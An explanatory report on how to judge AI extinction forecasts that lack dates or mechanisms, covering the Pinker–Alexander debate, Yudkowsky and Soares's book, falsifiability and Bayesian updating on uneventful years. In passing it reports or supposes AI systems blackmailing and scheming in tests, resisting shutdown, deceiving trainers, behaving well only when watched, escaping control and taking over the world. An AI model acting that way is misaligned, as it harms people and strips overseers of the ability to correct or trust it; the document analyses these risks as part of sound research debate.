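# Judging AI catastrophe forecasts that give no date or mechanism, and what their believers' commitment is worth as evidence

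## The forecasts in dispute and the tools for judging them

An AI catastrophe forecast is a claim that AI will kill most or all people, or that it will do so with some probability. A person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster is called their p(doom), and these estimates vary widely. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander listed several: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10 to 20% for the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some forecasts are undated, meaning they give no time by which they must come true. Some describe no mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that would lead to the deaths. A reader given neither a date nor a mechanism can't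 simply wait to see whether the forecast was right, and has little to examine in the meantime.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued about such forecasts in public. Pinker had been a sceptic since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear extinction by AI reason abstractly from a couple of assumptions, adding "one dubious assumption after another". On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough, and challenged him to a debate. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called formal debates a spectator sport and asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions. He still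 held that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

Alexander answered with his own open letter. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. On his view, any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his case doesn't depend on a philosophical claim about intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that the same process will produce GPT-7 and its successors, and that nobody has a compelling argument for where the improvement will level off. He also charged Pinker with having underrated each generation of language models since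 2019. If Alexander is right about the trend, it supports a forecast of superintelligence, but to forecast that anyone will die he needs further premises about what such a system would want and what it could do.

Pinker (2026) published his longest reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He noted that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and added, "He has not given dates."

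That complaint is half right. The one-in-five figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where Alexander dates much of his forecast but not the killing itself. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives it a 50% chance of coming within ten years of AGI. In the scenario he considers most likely, it comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. His 20% is the chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity, and he doesn't say when they would act on it. He also leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 and a 25% chance that the point of no return comes more than fifty years after AGI,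 so his forecast would not be refuted if everyone were still alive in 2080.

Alexander's 20% p(doom) is less precise than it looks. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", and Alexander had already supplied some evidence for that criticism. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, and he calculates that this should lower his p(doom) to perhaps 12%, but he keeps it at 20%. He argues that a pause is likelier in worlds that were going to turn out well anyway and that it mostly delays the danger, but he concedes that he may be over-attached to a number that does not sound too high or too low. The figure also depends on what counts as doom. If the first such AIs do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further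 30% chance that humanity's potential suffers permanent damage some other way, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values. Including those outcomes would raise his figure to 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%).

Pinker's side of the exchange needs the same scrutiny. His word "preposterous" gives no probability or date, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million could both use it.

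### What *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident than Alexander, and their forecast takes a different form. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the central sentence of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

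This forecast is conditional on something else happening first, and the condition is narrower than the title suggests. It excludes every AI system that exists today and any superintelligence whose builders had come to understand AI far better than anyone does now. Kraus describes Yudkowsky and Soares as uncertain about timing, and they hold only that someone will predictably build superintelligence "at some point". They do describe a mechanism. Engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them line by line, so the systems may acquire goals that nobody chose, and a superintelligence with such goals would see little use in keeping humans around. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and then takes over the world.

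Uneventful years can't disprove a claim of this form as long as nobody builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international treaty to stop the research, and if governments agreed to one and kept to it, nobody would ever find out whether the forecast was true. A claim of this form can still be well supported, as the warning on a bottle of poison is by chemistry and earlier poisonings, without anyone drinking from the bottle. But there are no earlier superintelligences, so the evidence has to come from arguments and from weaker systems. Kraus finds that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend (the problem of alignment), whether a misaligned one would actually defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first one exists. He thinks the thesis is unproven, but that it is far too early for sceptics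 to declare victory.

To turn a conditional forecast into a p(doom), a forecaster has to multiply it by the probability that somebody meets the condition. Two people can therefore agree about what superintelligence would do and still report very different numbers if one of them doubts that anyone will build it.

### Sorting forecasts by date and mechanism

Most forecasts now in circulation can be sorted by whether they give a time and whether they describe a mechanism. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes all the examples in the table except Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

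| | With a mechanism | Without a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **With a time** | One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project: an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 | Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic: more than 10% "within the next decade" |
| **Without a time** | Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by anything like current methods | A poster of the protest group Stop AI: "AI WILL KILL US ALL" |

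The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. *AI 2027* looks like the most exact of the four forecasts, but Alexander, one of its co-authors, put only about a 20% chance on events moving as fast as the scenario describes. Pinker acknowledges that 2027 was the group's most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Fewer forecasts belong in the bottom row than the usual complaint about undated prophecy implies. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. He named no year, but Roose's lifespan gives the forecast a deadline of some decades. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Christiano told a lecture audience in November 2026 that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them. Their lifespans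 set a deadline for that forecast too, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of many causes of death can still have a probability well under 50%. Hubinger's forecast covers a decade that ends in 2036.

A forecast with a short deadline is still imprecise if its outcome is loosely defined. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, gave a probability of "maybe 20%" for the coming year, but for an outcome that includes death, enslavement and the disruption of ordinary life by bioweapons or major wars. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity "might no longer be in control" of its future within three to twelve months. He gave no probability, and a loss of control need not kill anyone in that period. Believers also tend to give a more exact date for the machine than for the deaths. The Business Times reports that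 the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. Alexander's timetable follows the same pattern.

Some of the lowest estimates have the clearest deadlines because they come from organised forecasting exercises that require one. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and other experts. They put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% by the end of the century, and the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project in which the forecasters are AI systems. They give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing roughly a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. A deadline will make these forecasts easier to check but doesn't make them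 correct, and nobody can yet score them on AI catastrophe itself.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and odds

To decide what a piece of evidence does to a forecast, a reader needs a starting point and a way of moving from it. The starting point is the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The size of the move depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9 (one chance for, nine against):

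new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a believer gives the catastrophe a prior probability of 10%. Researchers then report that a new model tried to prevent its own shutdown in a test. The believer thinks such a report is 60% likely if the forecast is true and 30% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which doubles the believer's odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. A sceptic who starts at 1% and accepts the same ratio moves from odds of 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Both have fully accounted for the evidence, but they still disagree because their priors were so different. If the report were equally likely whether the forecast was true or false, the ratio would be 1 and neither should change their estimate.

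Much of the quarrel between Pinker and Alexander concerns evidence whose likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is good evidence that someone will eventually build superintelligence, since steady progress is more likely if superintelligence is possible to build than if it isn't. For the claim that superintelligence would then kill everyone, the same improvement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because someone who expects a friendly superintelligence would expect the same progress.

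### Whether a forecast is testable, probable or worth acting on

People who argue about AI catastrophe often fail to distinguish whether the forecast is testable, whether it is probable and whether it is worth acting on. A forecast that nobody can test may still be true, and having a clear deadline doesn't make a forecast probable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has a remedy for vague predictions, which Harford summarises as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everybody dies.

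Experts give a newcomer no agreed probability to start from. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method lies behind any of these numbers, and that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. All three could agree on a probability and still disagree about policy, because policy also depends on what a measure would require people to give up, whether it would work, and how much risk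 a society may impose on people who never agreed to it. The subject here is testability and probability, not policy.

The word "doomer" prejudges the answer, and people use it in different ways. Pinker writes of "doomer scenarios" as a criticism. Alexander used "doomer" in the title of his 2023 post as a matter of degree. The podcaster Liron Shapira cheerfully applies it to himself, inviting his audience aboard the "Doom Train" in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, puts the word in quotation marks to distance himself from it. Because these uses vary so much, the word is of little use for sorting people by what they think. This report instead uses "believer" for someone who gives the catastrophe a substantial probability, and "sceptic" for someone who gives it a very small one. Some of the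 people concerned would dislike the religious connotations of "believer", and Aaronson's 2% is a borderline case.

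## Restating the forecast so that it could turn out false

The least specific AI catastrophe forecast is that AI will kill everyone at some time. If people are still alive in 2100, or in 2200, a believer can answer that the time hasn't come yet. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) called claims of this form strictly existential statements, which assert that something exists without limiting where or when. His example is "There are white ravens". A single white raven would prove it, but no number of black ravens could refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. A single white raven would also refute a strictly universal statement such as "all ravens are black", which no number of black ravens could prove. Popper thought that the laws of nature are universal statements and compared them to prohibitions. The conservation of energy,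 for instance, rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it.

The forecast does not fit his category perfectly, because he reserved the word "strict" for statements that mention no particular thing, and this one mentions humanity. But it causes the same problem because it has no deadline. It could be refuted only if everyone died of something else first, such as an asteroid impact, and then nobody would be alive to check.

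Adding a date makes the forecast testable. "AI will kill everyone by 2100" would be false if anyone were alive in 2101.

A conditional forecast, such as "If anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone dies", is closer to a law of nature, because it rules out people surviving after such a machine is built. Nobody can test that until somebody builds one. Even then, the forecast sets no time limit for the deaths. If people were still alive ten years later, a believer could reply that the superintelligence was waiting to act. A conditional forecast therefore needs a deadline too, counted from the day its condition is met.

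### Prophecy, prediction and the missing witness

According to Popper, a scientist deduces a prediction from a general theory and a description of the starting conditions. If the prediction fails, at least one of those premises must be false, though the failure alone doesn't show which. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse for next August differs from a prophet because she has calculated it from the laws of motion and the measured positions of the sun, moon and Earth, and anyone can check those premises before August.

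Popper later used the contrast between prediction and prophecy against Marx. According to *Friday Philosophy*, a column from the Mises Institute, which is libertarian and itself opposed to Marx, the predictions Popper approved of have the form "if you want A, do B", while the prophecies he condemned have the form "A will happen". People can test the first kind by doing B and seeing whether A follows.

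By this standard "AI will kill us all" is a prophecy, while Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has the conditional form of a prediction. But people usually test a conditional prediction by bringing about its condition, and here that would mean building the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent. If somebody built one and everyone lived, that result also wouldn't show which of their premises was wrong. The machine might have had harmless goals, or it might have had dangerous goals but been unable to defeat humanity.

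If a forecast says humanity will be extinct by a certain date, people alive after that date can know it was wrong, but nobody would be left to confirm that it was right. One way around this is to forecast a lesser disaster that would leave witnesses, as the superforecasters did when they estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. Whether people's survival counts as evidence against an extinction forecast at all is a further problem.

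### The charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Critics often call the case for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge at length against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which begins with the remark that their critics think their work will destroy the world. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast being wrong, just as Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Neither interest shows whether the premises are true, so each premise needs checking separately. The replies considered here come from readers on two internet forums, not from Yudkowsky or Soares.

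The book's claim concerns AI systems trained by methods like today's, so Barnett and colleagues expect its support to come from experiments on today's systems. They find almost no such evidence in the chapter that makes the main argument. Instead, they find a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, and admit it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligences.

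A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, objected that logical arguments are evidence too. Some dangerous behaviour, such as an AI deceiving its trainers, may not appear until systems are very capable, and if a person can already work out how such a deception would work, a cleverer machine might too. This is a fair reason for concern but not a full answer, because the argument relies on premises about what training does to an AI, and experiments can provide evidence about those premises. The reader made a better point, that sceptics tend to dismiss experiments that do show such behaviour as contrived. A sceptic who asks for evidence from weaker systems should say in advance what result would count.

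Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence of this kind in an online appendix. They list six cases, including blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, several models that chose to kill a person in a scenario Anthropic had invented, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and that all of it is recognisably human. S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, disagreed, pointing to a fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed and that nobody has properly explained. He also doubted that human drives would be much comfort, since making such an AI safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. Another reader similarly argued that a person with selfish preferences would be dangerous too if they became superintelligent. For a forecast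 about deaths, it matters less whether an AI's goals are alien than whether they are compatible with people staying alive.

This part of the essay conflicts with its title's claim that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the six cases fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien drives, as Barnett and colleagues maintain, then the alien-drives theory has implications for present systems that have turned out wrong, so evidence can contradict it. Their more consistent complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares shield the theory from results they dislike.

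Barnett and colleagues use friendliness as their example. Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison makes the case against catastrophe look stronger than it is, since people know a great deal about their coworkers and nobody has trained a coworker to seem nice. S.K. added that no known model could yet take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing.

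But if misbehaviour in a test is evidence for the theory, good behaviour in the same test must be evidence against it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a report of misbehaviour was 60% likely if the forecast was true and 30% likely if it was false. The absence of a report would then be 40% likely if the forecast was true and 70% likely if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 4/7, which would lower a believer's probability from 10% to about 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that friendliness is only weak evidence, but they can't count the six bad cases and give the good ones no weight.

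Barnett and colleagues also criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's record. They write that the two anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet have declared each new result compatible with their theories. S.K. replies that nobody knows a goal one could safely give to an AI, which doesn't address this criticism. Popper held that a severe test requires a theory definite enough that nobody can quietly add new assumptions afterwards. But the criticism is about how two people have defended a theory, and somebody else could write the same theory down, fix its predictions in advance and test it.

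Barnett and colleagues' remaining objections concern whether the theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers to improve its performance. Evolution produced humans who love ice cream, which nobody could easily have foreseen, and they expect training to produce equally unforeseeable goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can act only on genes, which don't record what an organism learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every part of the network directly. They think human learning is a closer comparison, and give the example of a child who is raised where everyone condemns lending at interest and reliably grows up to condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have had much less success in teaching people to avoid extramarital sex.

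Barnett and colleagues also dispute the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle range between the two. Their example of something with that much power is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They say that developers made models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and patching them, and they expect the same method to work in the middle range. S.K. objected that current models probably know when people are testing them, so good test results may not predict how they will act outside tests.

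This premise matters most for testing the forecast. If AI systems pass slowly through a middle range of capability and behave there much as they will later, people will learn a good deal about the forecast before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the change is sudden, or if AI systems behave well only while people are watching, they may learn very little.

### Whether a forecast can be unfalsifiable on its own

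Barnett had made a similar charge earlier, in an online reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that its researchers rarely offer new predictions about events before the catastrophe, which makes their theories "appear unfalsifiable". He put the chance of extinction by AI this century, without a global pause, at "more like <20%", so he was not dismissing the danger, but he objected to the figure of more than 80% that several people at the institute seemed to hold. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to justify such high confidence should be able to use it to predict something new in the meantime.

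Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed about what "unfalsifiable" means. In his view the term describes a pair of theories that predict the same observations, not a single theory, so if a believer's theory is unfalsifiable, the sceptic's is too. He thought a sceptic in that position should admit to rejecting the theory because of a prior or for some other reason, and not count the lack of a test against it. Another participant defended the usual definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would logically contradict it. He gave the example that no finite wait could refute the claim that Jesus will return, but Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't.

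We can apply the two definitions to the forecast that someone will build a superintelligence and it will kill everyone. Under the usual definition, which gives the same result whoever the opponent is, this forecast is unfalsifiable because it could still come true however long we wait. Its denial is falsifiable, since the catastrophe would contradict it.

Under Kokotajlo's definition, whether the forecast is testable depends on who disputes it. If the opponent thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence, the forecast is testable now, because continued progress in AI is evidence against the opponent's view. But an opponent who expects a friendly superintelligence also expects that progress, so the two sides may not predict different observations until the superintelligence exists.

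Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for weighing the forecast, because it focuses on the observations that would separate two particular views. Under neither definition does it follow that an unfalsifiable forecast is false. The usual definition is also very hard to meet if applied strictly. Kokotajlo pointed out that the main theories in cosmology give almost any observation at least a tiny probability, so nothing could logically contradict them.

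But his definition doesn't answer Barnett's complaint about confidence. If two theories have predicted the same observations so far, those observations can't have changed the odds between them. A believer's 95% and a sceptic's 1% must then both come from the prior and the arguments. Kokotajlo accepted that it is right to be suspicious of people who, like fortune-tellers, avoid predictions that would set them apart. He thought the institute did better on this than the average intellectual, though worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

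### Untestable, untested and false

Calling a forecast "unfalsifiable" leaves unclear whether it is untestable in principle or only for now. "At some time AI will kill everyone" is untestable in principle, at least for anyone still alive. "If anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone dies within ten years" is untestable for now, because the test requires a machine that doesn't exist. "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2025" was testable and turned out to be false.

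Popper called strictly existential statements "metaphysical", meaning that they lie outside empirical science, but he noticed that such a statement can become testable as part of a wider theory. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare claim that this element exists gave chemists little guidance, and their failures to find it did not show that it didn't exist. They succeeded only after the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave them something definite to look for. A catastrophe forecast likewise becomes easier to test when it includes a mechanism that implies something observable beforehand, although some believers hold that one can predict the end without knowing the path.

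### A checklist, applied to the book's title

Someone who wants to make a catastrophe forecast testable has to settle six things.

- Outcome: what has to happen, how many people have to die, and how anyone would establish that AI was the cause.
- Condition: what has to come first, and who decides whether it has.
- Window: the time allowed, counted from a calendar date or from the day the condition is met.
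- Probability: a number for the outcome, given the condition.
- Rival forecast: the probability that someone who disagrees would give to the same outcome in the same window.
- Failure: the observation after which the forecaster will admit to having been wrong, or will at least lower the number.

The table applies the checklist to the sentence in which Yudkowsky and Soares spell out their title. All the numbers in the last column are invented.

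| | Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence | A testable restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Everyone, everywhere on Earth, dies | At least nine people in ten die, mostly through the actions of AI systems |
| Condition | Any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding | A panel chosen in advance finds that an AI trained by gradient descent beats the best human experts on a fixed list of mental tasks, and that nobody can pass a fixed test of predicting its goals |
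| Window | None | Ten years from the panel's finding |
| Probability | "Will", with no number | 95% |
| Rival forecast | None | 10%, from someone who expects developers to correct faults as they appear |
| Failure | None | Ten years after the finding, more than one person in ten is still alive |

The condition about current understanding needs the most care. If somebody built a superintelligence and it turned out to be friendly, a defender of the original sentence could say that its builders must have understood AI far better than anyone does today, since otherwise everyone would be dead. That defense would make the sentence true whatever happened. The restatement prevents this by having the panel rule on whether the condition is met before anyone knows the outcome.

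We can use the rival forecast's probability to measure how much a failure would count against the restated forecast. If most people were still alive after ten years, the restated forecast would have given that result a 5% chance and the rival a 90% chance, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 18. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then give the restated one a probability of about 5%. A 95% forecast allows for being wrong one time in twenty, so the result would not strictly refute it, but few people would need more evidence to reject it.

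Yudkowsky and Soares wrote almost none of this. The ten years, the 95%, the panel and the threshold of nine in ten are all additions. The 95% loosens the claim, because a disaster that spared a twentieth of humanity would now count. The ten-year limit narrows it by excluding a superintelligence that waited thirty years before killing everyone, which would fulfil the original forecast. If the restated forecast failed, the two men could fairly say that they had never made it, unless they had accepted its terms beforehand. It would therefore be useful to ask them, or anyone with a similar forecast, which numbers they would put in the last column.

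Sceptics can fill in the same six lines. Barnett and colleagues predict that while AI systems are in the middle range, people will be able to observe problems and correct course. They give no time window, no probability and no observation that would show they were wrong. A restatement with invented numbers might be that there is a 95% chance that no AI acting outside its developers' control will kill a thousand people in the five years after an AI system first evades its developers' control for a week. The prediction would fail if one did, and almost everyone would survive to observe the failure.

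## What years without a catastrophe and past failed doomsdays show

Once a forecast has a time window, each uneventful year in it is evidence against the forecast. That evidence is stronger the more risk the forecaster assigned to that year, and most AI catastrophe forecasts assigned very little to the year that has just passed.

### Five quiet years at a constant hazard rate

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest assumption is that the rate is constant. Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade can serve as an example. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Hubinger added that there was not yet a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

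Suppose we treat his figure as exactly 10% and spread the risk evenly over the ten years. The probability of getting through the decade is then 0.9, and the probability of getting through the first five years is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. For a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% per decade, the probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.9995. The likelihood ratio is 0.949/0.9995, or about 0.95. After five years without a catastrophe, a reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would lower the probability they give the believer's forecast from 50% to 48.7%.

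The table continues the calculation for longer waits.

| Quiet years | Probability at 10% per decade | Probability at 0.1% per decade | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability for the 10% forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 48.7% |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 47.4% |
| 50 | 0.590 | 0.995 | 0.59 | 37.2% |
| 100 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 0.35 | 26.0% |
| 220 | 0.098 | 0.978 | 0.10 | 9.1% |

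It would take about 220 years without a catastrophe to make the believer's forecast ten times less credible relative to the sceptic's. The absence of a catastrophe by 2031 would therefore barely strengthen the sceptic's case.

This calculation only works for forecasts with a deadline. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, quotes two estimates by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. One was a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. Under that forecast, and on the same even-risk assumption, the probability of five years without extinction is 0.974. The other estimate, from April 2024, put the existential threat at more than 50% but gave no period, so a reader can't work out how much each quiet year should lower it.

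### A forecast that expires in November 2027

In the post on X that Wennerberg quotes, which responded to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Shlegeris gave about a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. If that doesn't happen by November 2027, his forecast will have given the quiet year a probability of 0.8, while a sceptic at 0.1% will have given it 0.999. The likelihood ratio is about 0.8, which would lower a reader's confidence in his forecast over the sceptic's from 50% to 44%. That one year would count as much against Shlegeris's forecast as 21 quiet years would against the 10%-per-decade forecast.

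It would still be weak evidence, since anyone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi warned that if 2027 passes without a transformation, some people will say that everyone who took the possibility seriously has been discredited. He thought the forecasters should lose about as much credibility as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 American presidential election. Silver's final forecast gave Clinton about a 71% chance, while some rivals gave her 99%. A Clinton victory would have had a likelihood ratio of about 0.72 for Silver relative to those rivals, close to the figure for Shlegeris. Donald Trump's victory instead favoured Silver over them by about 29 to 1.

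The comparison is a fair defense of someone who said 20%, but not of someone who said 90%. It also gets weaker each year it is reused, because the probabilities multiply. If Shlegeris repeated his 20% forecast every November, the probability of five quiet years in a row would be 0.33 under his forecasts, and the probability of ten would be 0.11. By then a reader would have good reason to think his estimates were too high.

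### If the danger begins at a threshold

Many believers don't assume a constant hazard rate. Bensinger and colleagues make a conditional claim, much like Yudkowsky and Soares's, under which this particular danger is zero until somebody builds a superintelligence. A believer and a sceptic both expect to survive every year before then, so surviving those years has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for either view.

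Uneventful years can still change when a forecaster expects a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a believer gives a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence in the next five years and a 50% chance that it kills everyone soon afterwards. The total risk for the five years is 10%. If nobody has built one after five years, the believer should doubt the 20%, which was a claim about the pace of engineering, but keep the 50%, because nothing has tested it.

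The boldest dated forecasts of late 2026 are mostly about when powerful AI will arrive, rather than when it will cause a catastrophe. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Both forecasts assume that companies don't slow down. If they don't, and 2028 begins without AI that can automate all white-collar work, someone who said 65% will have given that outcome a probability of 0.35, while a hypothetical forecaster who said 5% will have given it 0.95. The likelihood ratio is about 0.37, which would seriously damage the first forecaster's credibility on timing but wouldn't settle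 what such an AI would do.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, separates several events that people group together as timelines, including the arrival of a given capability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Years could separate these events. If 2027 passed without a catastrophe, that would refute a forecast of mass death in 2027, but it might not show that humanity had kept control, since a patient AI could hide its position.

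The threshold argument works only if the forecaster fixes the threshold in advance. If a forecaster had said that the danger begins with AI that can do a researcher's job, and such an AI then worked for a decade without killing anyone, the forecaster could not raise the threshold and still claim that the decade was uninformative.

### The hope function

Sometimes people know that an event must happen within a certain period if it happens at all, but not when. The psychologists Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold studied this situation in *The ups and downs of the hope function in a fruitless search* (1994). In their best-known example, someone is looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

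Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk. It also makes it more likely that the letter is in the next drawer, because fewer drawers remain. If *k* drawers have turned out to be empty, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the letter is in the desk = 0.1 × (8 − *k*) / (1 − 0.1*k*)

probability that it is in the next drawer = 0.1 / (1 − 0.1*k*)

At the start, the chance that the item is in one of the eight drawers is 80%, and the chance that it is in the next drawer opened is 10%. After four empty drawers, these chances are 67% and 17%. After seven, both are 33%, since only one drawer is left.

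The same reasoning applies to decades as to drawers. A hypothetical believer gives an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone within eight decades, with each decade equally likely. If the first four pass without a catastrophe, the believer should lower the overall forecast from 80% to 67% and raise the forecast for the coming decade from 10% to 17%. These changes are consistent because both follow from the original numbers, although to a sceptic the believer may seem to grow more frightened each time the forecast fails.

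The result depends on the forecast having a deadline, just as the desk has a last drawer. After eight decades without a catastrophe, this believer's probability would be zero. Someone who then added another eight decades would be making a new forecast, and should admit that the old one failed. A forecast with no deadline is like a desk with an unlimited number of drawers. The believer can still lose confidence as decades pass, but only after saying how the probability is divided among them.

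### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Some researchers think that people who study extinction risk have to correct for the fact that they are alive, which the arithmetic so far has not done. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists use the traces of past disasters to estimate how often such disasters happen. But nobody can find traces of a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, so the record leaves out the worst cases. The three called this gap the anthropic shadow and concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of such disasters.

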